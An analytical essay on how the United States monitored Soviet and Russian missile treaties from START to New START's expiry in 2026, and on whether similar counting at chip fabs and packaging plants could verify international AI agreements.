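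The committee accepted this, but wrote that the same gaps would have prompted much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective. START's monitoring therefore met the American test partly because the opponent had changed. According to the Office of the Historian, the Senate approved the treaty on 1 October 1992. Senators had recommended requiring the president to report within 180 days on compliance and the military significance of violations, the subject on which the Joint Chiefs had declined to give a number.

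## What monitoring found and how it was cut back, 1990 to 2026

The compliance report that the Senate had demanded reached Congress in March 1993. It had to compare the military significance of Soviet violations of five agreements with that of Soviet compliance. The administration sent 11 pages on violations, about two on compliance and little more than one on the comparison, and left "military significance" out of the title. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister (2005) called the administration's report poor scholarship. He is a physicist who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when it wrote the requirement.

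The list of INF Treaty violations was modest. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty required the two to travel separately, but they had told the United States about nearly 200 of these journeys. Two of the 718 SS-12s that were eventually destroyed turned up at a base after the Soviets should have removed them. Some SS-20s stood briefly outside the boundaries of two elimination sites, and the two governments redrew the boundaries. The list also included the Soviet refusal to allow X-rays at Votkinsk in March 1990.

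Hafemeister judged that none of this mattered militarily and that most of it was sloppiness. He was a sympathetic judge, since he believed the Cold War could not have ended peacefully without the INF Treaty, but it is hard to see what military purpose two stray SS-12s would have served.

Another dispute arose at the Votkinsk gate on 25 December 1993, when Russia sent out what it declared to be a training model of a new silo-based ICBM and refused to let the inspectors use all the agreed procedures. The State Department concluded that Russia had failed to comply with several provisions of the treaty. According to Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, the two sides settled the dispute by replacing the American right to image a canister's contents with a right to "selective imaging". Schneider, a longstanding critic of arms control with Russia, calls this an amendment made without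 the Senate's consent. The United States may have lost less than this suggests, because the 1989 rules had already limited the X-rays to narrow strips of the missile.

### Seventy-two SS-23s

The most serious INF case of those years involved SS-23s, ballistic missiles in the treaty's shorter range class, that no inspector had found. The Soviets declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, and had to finish by 1 November 1989. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own SS-23s. The United States then learned that there were 72 SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet declaration had left out these missiles, which made up 23 per cent of the 311 SS-23s now known to have existed.

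The Soviet government said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force, to the three countries, none of which was a party. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and by the Soviet account these no longer belonged to the Soviet Union. American lawyers read several articles together and concluded that the treaty also banned transfers from the day it was signed. A transfer in the months between signature and entry into force would therefore be consistent with the Soviet explanation but violate the treaty as the American lawyers read it.

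In September 1991 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the Soviet Union had run what amounted to "an undisclosed program of cooperation" with its allies. The agency repeated an earlier finding that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. It also found a probable but narrow violation in the Soviets' failure to destroy the reentry vehicles associated with these missiles in the way the treaty required.

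The Americans had never asked about such programmes during the talks. According to the Senate committee's report on START, which Hafemeister quotes, this was partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. The German and Czechoslovak governments later promised to destroy their SS-23s, while Bulgaria made conflicting statements.

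This was the easiest of the concealment scenarios, in which existing missiles are left out of the first declaration. According to the Soviet account, the 72 missiles had been transferred before American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk. Other inspectors could visit only listed sites. American intelligence had also missed the missiles or failed to recognise them, even though they were in countries that bordered NATO members. They were discovered because the East German government fell.

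Some American analysts suspected the Soviets of hiding SS-20s. This case supports the critics by showing that a few dozen mobile missiles could escape notice for years. But these missiles became public knowledge within months of a change of government, while no hidden SS-20s have surfaced in the decades since the Soviet Union broke up. A hidden stock of 350 SS-20s would also have been five times as large as this one.

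### The 9M729 cruise missile

The next serious case was the 9M729, a new Russian cruise missile fired from a truck. According to press reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), the United States noticed worrying activities as early as 2008, and officials began mentioning them to members of Congress in late 2011. They raised the matter with Russia several times in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department announced its finding that Russia had broken the ban on possessing, producing or flight-testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km.

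The public learned little about the evidence. The State Department listed the kinds of information it had given Russia, including the internal name of the launcher's chassis, the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. It also said Russia had tried to disguise the programme, and Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how in November 2018. Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so each series might have looked legal by itself, and analysts had to recognise that both used the same missile.

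Outsiders had trouble even identifying the missile. In February 2014 Schneider wrote that it was almost certainly the R-500, citing Russian press reports and photographs of its launcher. The State Department later said it was a different missile. The name 9M729 became public only in November 2017, when a White House official used it at a workshop.

Russia denied any violation. For years it would not acknowledge that the missile existed, and when it did, it said the range was within the legal limit. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), reports that photographs of debris confirmed in early 2026 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine. The debris proves that the missile is in service but does not by itself show how far it can fly.

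Inspectors at Votkinsk could not have caught any of this. Their right to look for INF missiles had ended in May 2001, seven years before the first reported signs. Votkinsk made ballistic missiles, and the treaty gave the Americans no post at a Russian cruise missile factory. A cruise missile is also much shorter than the 14-metre vehicles the inspectors could examine, so it could have left the plant in an ordinary truck. Even inspectors at the right factory would have struggled. Analysts thought the 9M729 might resemble the Kalibr, a legal ship-launched missile, and inspectors cannot tell from a missile's measurements how far it will fly or what will launch it.

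The ban on flight tests worked better. Reagan's officials had argued in 1988 that nobody could rely on missiles they could not test. Russia evidently agreed, since it tested this missile, and the tests exposed it. The monitoring also met Nitze's standard of giving the United States time to respond. Russia deployed the missile around December 2016, more than two years after the American finding, and Defense Secretary James Mattis said it gave Russia no significant military advantage.

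The response was much weaker than the detection. American officials complained at repeated meetings, including one of the treaty's commission in November 2016, and considered new weapons and sanctions. The United States withdrew in August 2019, five years after its finding. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. In this case, as Dewey had predicted in 1987, detection did not lead to action that changed Moscow's behaviour.

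### From inspectors to notices

By then the two countries had cut back their monitoring of ballistic missiles. START expired on 5 December 2009, and the American inspectors left Votkinsk. New START did not enter into force until 5 February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a treaty right to inspect anything.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia had both hoped to reduce the cost and complexity of START's notices and inspections and to interfere less with military operations. The Bush administration had wanted only limits on declared warheads, with some of START's monitoring in an annex, rather than a full replacement treaty. Russia preferred to keep START's structure of detailed limits and counting rules. The Obama administration agreed to a formal treaty. Both negotiating teams included former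 START inspectors.

| Subject | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 6,000, using a fixed number for each missile type | 1,550, using the number actually on each missile |
| Mobile ICBMs | Separate ceiling of 1,100 warheads | No separate ceiling |
| Spare missiles | At most 250 for mobile launchers | No limit on missiles; 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not |
| Missiles leaving Votkinsk | American inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice from Russia |
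| Unique identifiers | ICBMs for mobile launchers | All missiles |
| Main inspections per year | 15 to check data and 10 to count warheads | 18 |
| Displays for satellites | Up to seven a year | None |

Under New START, a team visiting a missile base could check the declared data and count warheads on the same trip, so the fall from 25 inspections to 18 reduced monitoring less than it appears. The identifiers improved on the earlier ones by also covering silo-based and submarine missiles. In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notices.

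The biggest change for mobile missiles was at the factory. In place of their inspectors' tally, the Americans now had Russia's count, sent two days ahead so that they could point a satellite at the plant. This works well for a missile that Russia announces. Suppose, though, that the plant ships 30 missiles in a year and announces only 25. Inspectors at the gate could look inside any railcar long enough to hold one of the other five. A satellite would have to photograph the railcar as it left, and an analyst would have to realise that it was carrying a missile. If the chance of that is 5 per cent for each departure, the chance of catching at least one of the five is:

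1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Even 5 per cent is probably too high, because the missiles travelled in closed railcars. The Americans might find one of the five later, if inspectors at a base or depot read a number that was not on the list, but they would never see a missile that stayed in a secret depot.

### Was the gate still worth its cost?

The Obama administration said that New START's inspections would be simpler and less costly, partly because both sides had learned from 15 years of START. The monitoring post at the Votkinsk gate had also lost most of its purpose. Its production count had helped to enforce START's cap on spare mobile missiles, but New START dropped that cap, so a missile sent from Votkinsk to a depot no longer counted against any limit.

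The arrangement had also become one-sided. The only plant still monitored was Russian, and Russian officials could reasonably object to foreigners living outside it when no Russians lived outside an American missile plant. Brooks's remark that large stocks of spares had not turned out to be a real problem suggests another reason for cutting back the monitoring.

Critics could answer that dropping the cap on spare missiles was itself part of the weakening. Russia could now legally build up the stock of missiles that a hidden force would need, and would have to conceal only the launchers and crews. With no displays, it also no longer had to worry that hidden launchers near a base might have to leave in a hurry. The new limits made any hidden force more important, because the 300 extra warheads that would have added 5 per cent to START's total would add 19 per cent to New START's.

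In the Senate debate, some questioned whether the new measures would give the United States enough information to detect violations, while others worried that Russian inspectors would learn too much about American forces. Senator Jon Kyl had warned in November 2009 that the United States would lose a significant source of information when START ended. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010.

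The defenders have been right so far about what Russia would do. No hidden force of mobile ICBMs has publicly come to light, and the State Department's compliance report for 2020 found both countries in full compliance with New START. This record is weaker evidence than it would have been under START, because the Americans had fewer ways to find such a force under New START. A better reason to doubt that Russia built one is that it would gain little, since it has an easier way to add warheads. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent just by loading more warheads on the missiles and bombers it already has.

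The cutback therefore looks reasonable for the period when inspectors still visited the bases, though it depended on relations with Russia staying fairly good. Keeping the post at Votkinsk would not have removed that dependence, since a government that later refused all inspectors would have closed the post too. Because of the cutback, the Americans still lack an independent count of the missiles that left the plant between December 2009 and the end of inspections in 2020.

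### The inspectors stop coming

Inspections stopped by mutual agreement in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recalled his explanation that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also demanded that Britain and France join arms control talks.

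Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but it ended inspections, data exchanges and meetings of the treaty's commission. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). It then withheld American data and barred Russian inspectors in response. The treaty formally stayed in force for another three years.

Satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside each missile, which New START limited. Article III of the treaty defines the number of warheads on missiles as "the number of reentry vehicles emplaced" on them (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). American inspectors used to check this number by choosing a missile at a base and counting its reentry vehicles, which were usually covered to hide their design.

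It is possible to estimate what this check was worth. The treaty allowed up to ten such inspections a year. Suppose that Russia had put undeclared extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles, and that each inspection examined one missile at random. The chance that ten inspections would find at least one of the altered missiles is:

1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Over two years the chance would be 88 per cent. The real chance was lower because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases, but a Russian planner had to take the risk seriously until March 2020, after which it was zero.

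### What the 2026 finding alleges

The last Russian figures, from 1 September 2022, showed 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. The warhead count was one below the limit.

In January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) reported that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit during 2024. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The next annual report was released in January 2026, according to CBS News, a few weeks before the treaty expired. Its main finding, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), was that Russia "likely exceeded" the deployed warhead limit towards the end of 2025.

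The alleged excess thus concerns warheads loaded on deployed missiles. The quoted passages contain no accusation that Russia had too many missiles or launchers, or that it hid mobile missiles. The department also assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the limits in 2025. It could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not determine that the noncompliance threatened American national security.

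Russia could have gone slightly over the limit without planning to break out of the treaty. It has 12 missile submarines with 16 missiles each, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that these missiles carry about 704 warheads in total, or about 59 per submarine. If one submarine loaded its missiles after a refit before another had unloaded, the total could rise by about 4 per cent of the limit for a few weeks. With working data exchanges and inspections, the Americans could have asked about such an increase and checked the answer. Nothing published shows that this happened in 2025, and Russia may simply have added warheads.

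Outside estimates cannot confirm or rule out an excess of this size. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's land-based missiles carry about 892 warheads. Adding the 704 on submarines gives 1,596, which is 46 above the limit before counting any bombers. Yet they write that Russia appears to have stayed below the limits, so they evidently do not think their estimate is precise enough to prove a violation. They used to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried from the treaty's published totals, and they expect their confidence to decline without new data.

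President Donald Trump said when the treaty expired that Russia was "grossly" violating it. That fairly describes Russia's years-long refusal to allow inspections, but it doesn't fit the warhead finding well. Schneider writes that the State Department revealed that Russia likely exceeded the limits more than once, and he suggests that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates. He points out that nobody has inspected the missiles since March 2020. The lack of inspections made a large increase possible, but it isn't evidence that one took place. In March 2026 US Strategic Command put the whole Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for long-range forces. Military estimates tend to be high, so a hidden surplus of thousands would be surprising.

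The 2026 finding on the warhead limit was still weaker than the one against the 9M729, for which American officials could give Russia test coordinates and the names of companies. In 2026 they offered only a probability, and much of their uncertainty came from Russia's halt to monitoring.

### Since the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer would not by itself have brought back inspectors or data. The United States gave no formal answer before the treaty ended.

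Axios reported that the United States and Russia were close to a deal to observe New START for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty, according to Wolf of Fox News. But *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that when the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, was asked whether there was an agreement to keep to the old terms, she answered "Not to my knowledge". On 11 February Russian officials said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal".

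American officials had reasons besides the suspected violations for letting New START lapse. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He pointed to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and to China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

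Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia, no longer bound by New START, could arm its bombers within hours or days but would need months to load all its submarines fully and several years to change the warheads on all its ICBMs. American satellites might notice unusual activity at the bases during that time. Until New START ended, the Senate required the executive branch to certify every year that satellites and other national technical means were sufficient to monitor Russian compliance, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out.

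The two militaries agreed in February to restore a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021, but it does not give either side the right to count the other's weapons. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but with no timetable or plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). None of the declaration's four points provides for monitoring, according to the Romanian text published in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026).

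The United States therefore relies again on satellites and other intelligence to count Russian missiles, as it did after SALT I in 1972. Its position is worse in one respect, because SALT I barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites, and New START's similar ban expired with the treaty.

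## Testing chip fabrication as a factory gate for AI

American inspectors could learn a lot from outside the fence at Votkinsk, partly because the Soviet Union had only a few plants that could assemble large solid-fuel missiles. Another would have taken years to build and might well have attracted attention. Each missile was also so big that it could leave the plant only by one road or one railway line, and so few left in a year that inspectors could examine every one. Outsiders did not know exactly how many missiles already existed, but their main estimates for the SS-20 ran from about 550 to 1,200, which was a manageable range. The Soviet government had also agreed to let the inspectors live at Votkinsk.

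Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked how much of this experience would carry over to AI. He described several measures, including permanent monitoring at the gates of fabs, the factories that make chips. He wanted to show that such a system was possible but did not recommend it. The idea is attractive because the largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. But a chip is small enough to carry in a pocket, the industry makes millions of them a year, and most of the leading fabs are in Taiwan.

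### How an AI chip is made

A finished AI chip combines parts from several companies. The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuits onto a silicon disc, or wafer, about 30 cm across. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it.

Fabs use these machines to turn blank wafers into processors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, owns most of the advanced fabs. Its customers include Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced capacity at about 90 per cent. Its estimates of TSMC's wafer shipments in 2025, based on the company's revenue, add up to about 3.4 million wafers of the two generations that leading AI chips use. One wafer can yield dozens of AI processors,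 but the same fabs also make chips for phones and laptops.

An AI processor needs a fast supply of data, which it gets from stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed beside it. Only three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The market for it roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

In the next step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processors and memory on a common base. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through its version of this process, called CoWoS. Epoch assumes that after a processor leaves the fab, packaging begins about two weeks later and the finished chip is sold at about ten weeks.

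| Stage | Who controls it | What a monitor could learn there |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Which fabs can print the finest circuits |
| Processors on wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced capacity | How many wafers leave, for AI and for everything else |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | How many memory stacks are available for AI chips |
| Packaging | TSMC | How many finished AI chips there are |

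ASML is the narrowest point in the chip supply chain by number of companies. But its machines run for years, so a monitor who watched its deliveries would learn who could build an advanced fab, not how many chips the fab made. Packaging is the closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk, because nearly every high-end AI chip goes through it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how governments could enforce AI agreements, finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield.

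Packaging may not remain a chokepoint. According to the industry estimates that Epoch uses, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and should reach about 100,000 by the end of 2026. If one company can expand a process almost fivefold in two years, others can probably learn it too, whereas an EUV machine looks much harder to copy.

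### Eighty missiles and 18 million chips

If inspectors at a plant shipping 80 missiles a year missed 1 per cent of them, they would miss four missiles in five years.

The same error is much more serious for AI chips. Analysts usually convert chips of different power into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Five leading designers together shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Four quarters at that rate would make 18 million, so a 1 per cent error would be:

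18,000,000 × 0.01 = 180,000 H100 equivalents a year

The number of physical chips would be smaller, because newer chips have more computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s, so about 78,000 TPUv7s would account for the whole error.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's maximum speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If the missing chips reached 40 per cent of that speed and ran for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform:

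180,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations

The most powerful AI systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The missing chips could perform more than 100 times that many operations in three months.

| Counting error | Missiles missed, out of 80 | H100 equivalents missed, out of 18 million | Operations those chips could perform in 90 days |
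|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 180,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 18,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.01% | 0.008 | 1,800 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Training runs have grown since 2024, so a government that wanted to match the current leaders would need more chips than the bottom row shows. But the table covers only one year's errors, and a cheater could save up chips over several years.

How accurate the count must be depends on how many chips a violation would take. Baker assumed it would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. At its late-2025 rate, the industry ships 10,000 H100 equivalents in about five hours and 100,000 in two days. A plant making 80 missiles a year would need almost four years to produce 300 single-warhead SS-25s, so inspectors at Votkinsk could have made large errors without missing a force that mattered. Inspectors of chip production could miss no more than about one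 chip in 1,800 if they wanted to rule out a 10,000-chip violation.

Outside analysts cannot count that precisely. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's output of its most advanced wafers were 4 to 13 per cent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another research firm, in each quarter of 2025. For most of Epoch's estimates of chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end.

A tally also needs a starting figure. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips already delivered at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. This total is probably more reliable than the separate estimates behind it, since Nvidia has disclosed some of its own sales. In relative terms, then, the starting stock of AI chips may be no more uncertain than the number of SS-20s was in 1988. Growth would also make the old stock matter less. If production stayed at its late-2025 rate, chips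 delivered before 2026 would make up only about 30 per cent of the total after two years:

15 ÷ (15 + 2 × 18) ≈ 0.29

Old chips could still be numerous enough for a violation, and inspectors would have to find them somewhere other than at a factory.

### Counting inside the fence

Inspectors at Votkinsk could let through any vehicle too short to hold a complete SS-20. A similar size check would not work at a chip factory, where an employee could carry a processor out in a lunch box. The thief would then need a secret packaging line, because a bare processor is of little use until it is packaged with memory. A finished chip stolen from the packaging plant would need no further work.

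Baker describes three ways a government could secretly make AI chips. It could report fewer chips than its declared machines produced, install undeclared machines in a declared fab, or build a secret fab. To catch under-reporting, inspectors could put sensors on the machines or their power supplies, check the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor its gate. To find undeclared machines, they could compare the building with its plans, look for hidden rooms, and watch for machine parts coming in.

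These measures would need much more access than the Soviets ever gave. Monitoring the gate at Votkinsk suited both governments because the missiles were big enough to count from outside, so the Americans did not need to see how workers built them. Sensors on a fab's machines would sit next to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Baker thinks the risk to these secrets is manageable if engineers first develop inspection methods that protect them. He points out that states have let cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs, and that New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers.

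Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. They rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, and chip counts in data centres, as highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. Inspectors would use cameras, interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab had its claimed capacity and was making no unauthorised chips. But the rating assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, on a global scale. It shows that the technology is nearly ready, but not whether any government would accept such monitoring.

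Inspectors could also check one stage of production against another. Suppose a packaging plant declares a million AI chips, each with eight memory stacks, and the memory makers have shipped it 8.3 million stacks. If 2 per cent of the stacks are lost to failed packaging, the plant should have needed:

8,000,000 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 8,160,000 stacks

About 140,000 stacks are then unaccounted for, enough for more than 17,000 extra chips. But if the true loss could be anywhere between 1 and 4 per cent, an honest plant could have needed between 8.08 and 8.33 million stacks, so the discrepancy does not prove that the plant made extra chips. A dishonest plant could also report good chips as defective. Votkinsk did not have this problem, because inspectors would have asked to see the missiles if the plant had written off a few per cent of its finished ones as scrap.

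Unfinished chips would complicate the count further. If packaging and testing take about eight weeks, then at the late-2025 rate about 2.8 million H100 equivalents are in that process at any time, and inspectors would have to distinguish late chips from missing ones. But the long production chain would also make cheating harder, because a cheater would have to falsify the records of the fab, the memory makers and the packaging plant consistently.

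Large numbers are no obstacle when inspectors want to know whether the chips they can see are what the owner says they are. Suppose that 10,000 of the 18 million chips shipped in a year lack a security feature that the treaty requires. To have a 90 per cent chance of testing at least one of them, inspectors would need to test n chips at random, where:

1 − (1 − 10,000/18,000,000)ⁿ = 0.90, which gives n ≈ 4,100

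That is about one chip in 4,400. At Votkinsk, where output was small, opening eight of 80 missiles gave only a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten disguised SS-20s. But randomly sampling the chips on hand provides no information about chips that have already left.

A complete halt in production would be easier to verify than a count of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes the option of shutting down particular fabs and confirming it with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt in production as the fallback if tracking fails. A halt would have the same advantage that a ban on missiles had over a limit, since any sign of work at a closed fab would be a violation. But it would be far more disruptive, because the advanced fabs also make chips for phones and computers, whereas the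 Soviet Union could give up the SS-20 without disrupting any civilian economy.

### Could anyone hide a second fab?

Counting chips as they leave a fab, like counting missiles as they left Votkinsk, is of little use if a government can easily build another plant in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for leading AI chips is now too large and complex to run in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines could prevent secret production "for years", and that building a whole supply chain covertly would be very difficult. A government would also need some of the hundreds to thousands of people with the relevant expertise, and other countries might notice that they had left their usual jobs.

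Wasil and colleagues suggest using overhead imagery to find semiconductor plants by their appearance and heat. This would probably detect a large new fab being built on an empty site. It would be less useful for finding a few undeclared machines in one wing of a fab that already made ordinary chips. Even the Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed at first, though its purpose was recognizable from its shape, and satellite images cannot show which chips a fab is making. No secret advanced fab is known, so these judgements cannot be tested against a real case.

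Even a small amount of secret production would matter. If a wafer yields 30 AI chips, 100,000 chips need about 3,300 wafers, or 0.1 per cent of what TSMC shipped in 2025 from its two most advanced generations. But making even a few advanced wafers is difficult, because a fab needs much of the same equipment and expertise to make a few thousand as to make a few million.

That difficulty also decreases as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, then after three years of this it would need:

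100,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3,700 chips

At 30 chips per wafer, that is about 120 wafers. A cheater could also avoid the most advanced machines by using a larger number of older, less efficient chips. Scher and Thiergart add that highly capable AI might help find new ways of making chips.

This is less alarming for two reasons. First, a country with far more chips would use the same improvements to build stronger systems, so a small secret project might stay well behind. That lead offers little protection, though, if even a modest level of ability is dangerous. Second, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab would remain bigger and easier to detect than a secret data centre using the same number of chips, and they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first.

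### The Chinese plants

China already makes AI chips. Huawei, its leading designer, shipped the equivalent of about 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. That was only 3 per cent of the total for the five designers, which suggests that production was still concentrated around TSMC. But at that rate Huawei would ship about 530,000 H100 equivalents a year, more than five times the upper end of Baker's range for a serious violation. If an agreement covered TSMC but not China's own fabs, its inspectors would have almost no idea how many chips China had.

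Outsiders know less about this production than about TSMC's. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and statements, but for Huawei it has to combine other analysts' estimates. For Cambricon, another Chinese designer, it starts from the annual report, which gives one production total for all the company's products. None of these sources shows the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Two fabs could process the same number of wafers and produce very different numbers of working chips, so an American analyst who counted wafers from procurement records might still badly misjudge how many working chips were made.

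Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to an Epoch estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing capacity abroad. It counts chips regardless of who made them, so the increase is weak evidence about how well Chinese fabs are doing. A July 2026 Wall Street Journal report on China's effort to catch up, also quoted in the newsletter, described Huawei as already leading the way in reducing dependence on foreign chips.

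Under a treaty, China could declare its fabs and admit inspectors, so more production in declared fabs would not by itself defeat the monitoring. It would be a greater problem if China made its own EUV lithography machines. As long as ASML is the only maker, its sales records could give inspectors a nearly complete list of the places to watch. Inspectors would also have to monitor any Chinese company that made equivalent machines, and they could not know about machines it had delivered before they arrived. Export controls already give China a strong reason to develop such machines by keeping ASML from selling it EUV equipment.

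### Inspectors in Taiwan

The Votkinsk plant belonged to the country under inspection, so the Soviet government could order its managers to open a railcar. Scher and Thiergart envisage an AI agreement mainly between the United States and China, but the fabs that make most American companies' AI chips are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China would want proof that TSMC was not secretly supplying the United States, and Taiwan's government would be reluctant to let Chinese officials live outside its most valuable factories. China would find it just as hard to sign an agreement that included Taiwan as a full party.

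Inspectors from an international body might be acceptable to everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, sends inspectors to countries that are not parties to any American-Russian treaty. But with international inspectors, Washington and Beijing would both have to trust a count that their own people had not made, whereas the Americans did their own measuring at Votkinsk and the Soviets did theirs at Magna.

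The history of nuclear inspections suggests that Taiwan would bargain hard. Baker notes that countries tended to resist inspection of the stages of production they led. Major producers of uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. The nuclear powers eased other countries' fears of commercial disadvantage by accepting inspection of their own civilian plants. A similar offer for chips might put inspectors at Micron's memory plants and TSMC's newer fabs in Arizona, as well as at fabs in Taiwan.

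Monitoring Chinese fabs would be more like the monitoring at Votkinsk, since China would be admitting foreigners to plants on its own soil to count what they produce. It would presumably demand something equal in return, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. The United States could then offer its plant at Magna because the government had authority over the site. It has no such authority over Taiwan's fabs and so cannot offer them, although it has considerable influence over the companies that buy from them.

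### What the nuclear record supports

Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include developing acceptably priced inspection methods that protected secrets. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early, with legal powers they could extend when the political will arose. Baker did much of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI chips, though he says in the paper that the views are his own.

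Baker found that the strongest widely used system in each kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. For the INF Treaty, START and New START, he counted only one accusation of a serious secret violation, over the 9M729 cruise missile. This count slightly understates the problems because it omits the SS-23s that inspectors missed in Eastern Europe. Baker also wrote before the 2026 finding on New START's warhead limit.

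His account of the failures is more useful for judging a chip gate. Under their original agreements with the IAEA, countries without nuclear weapons had to declare their nuclear material, and inspectors checked the facilities that held it. No country is known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from a facility under these agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed, and part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared ones. In three of the four countries where the IAEA later investigated undeclared sites, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

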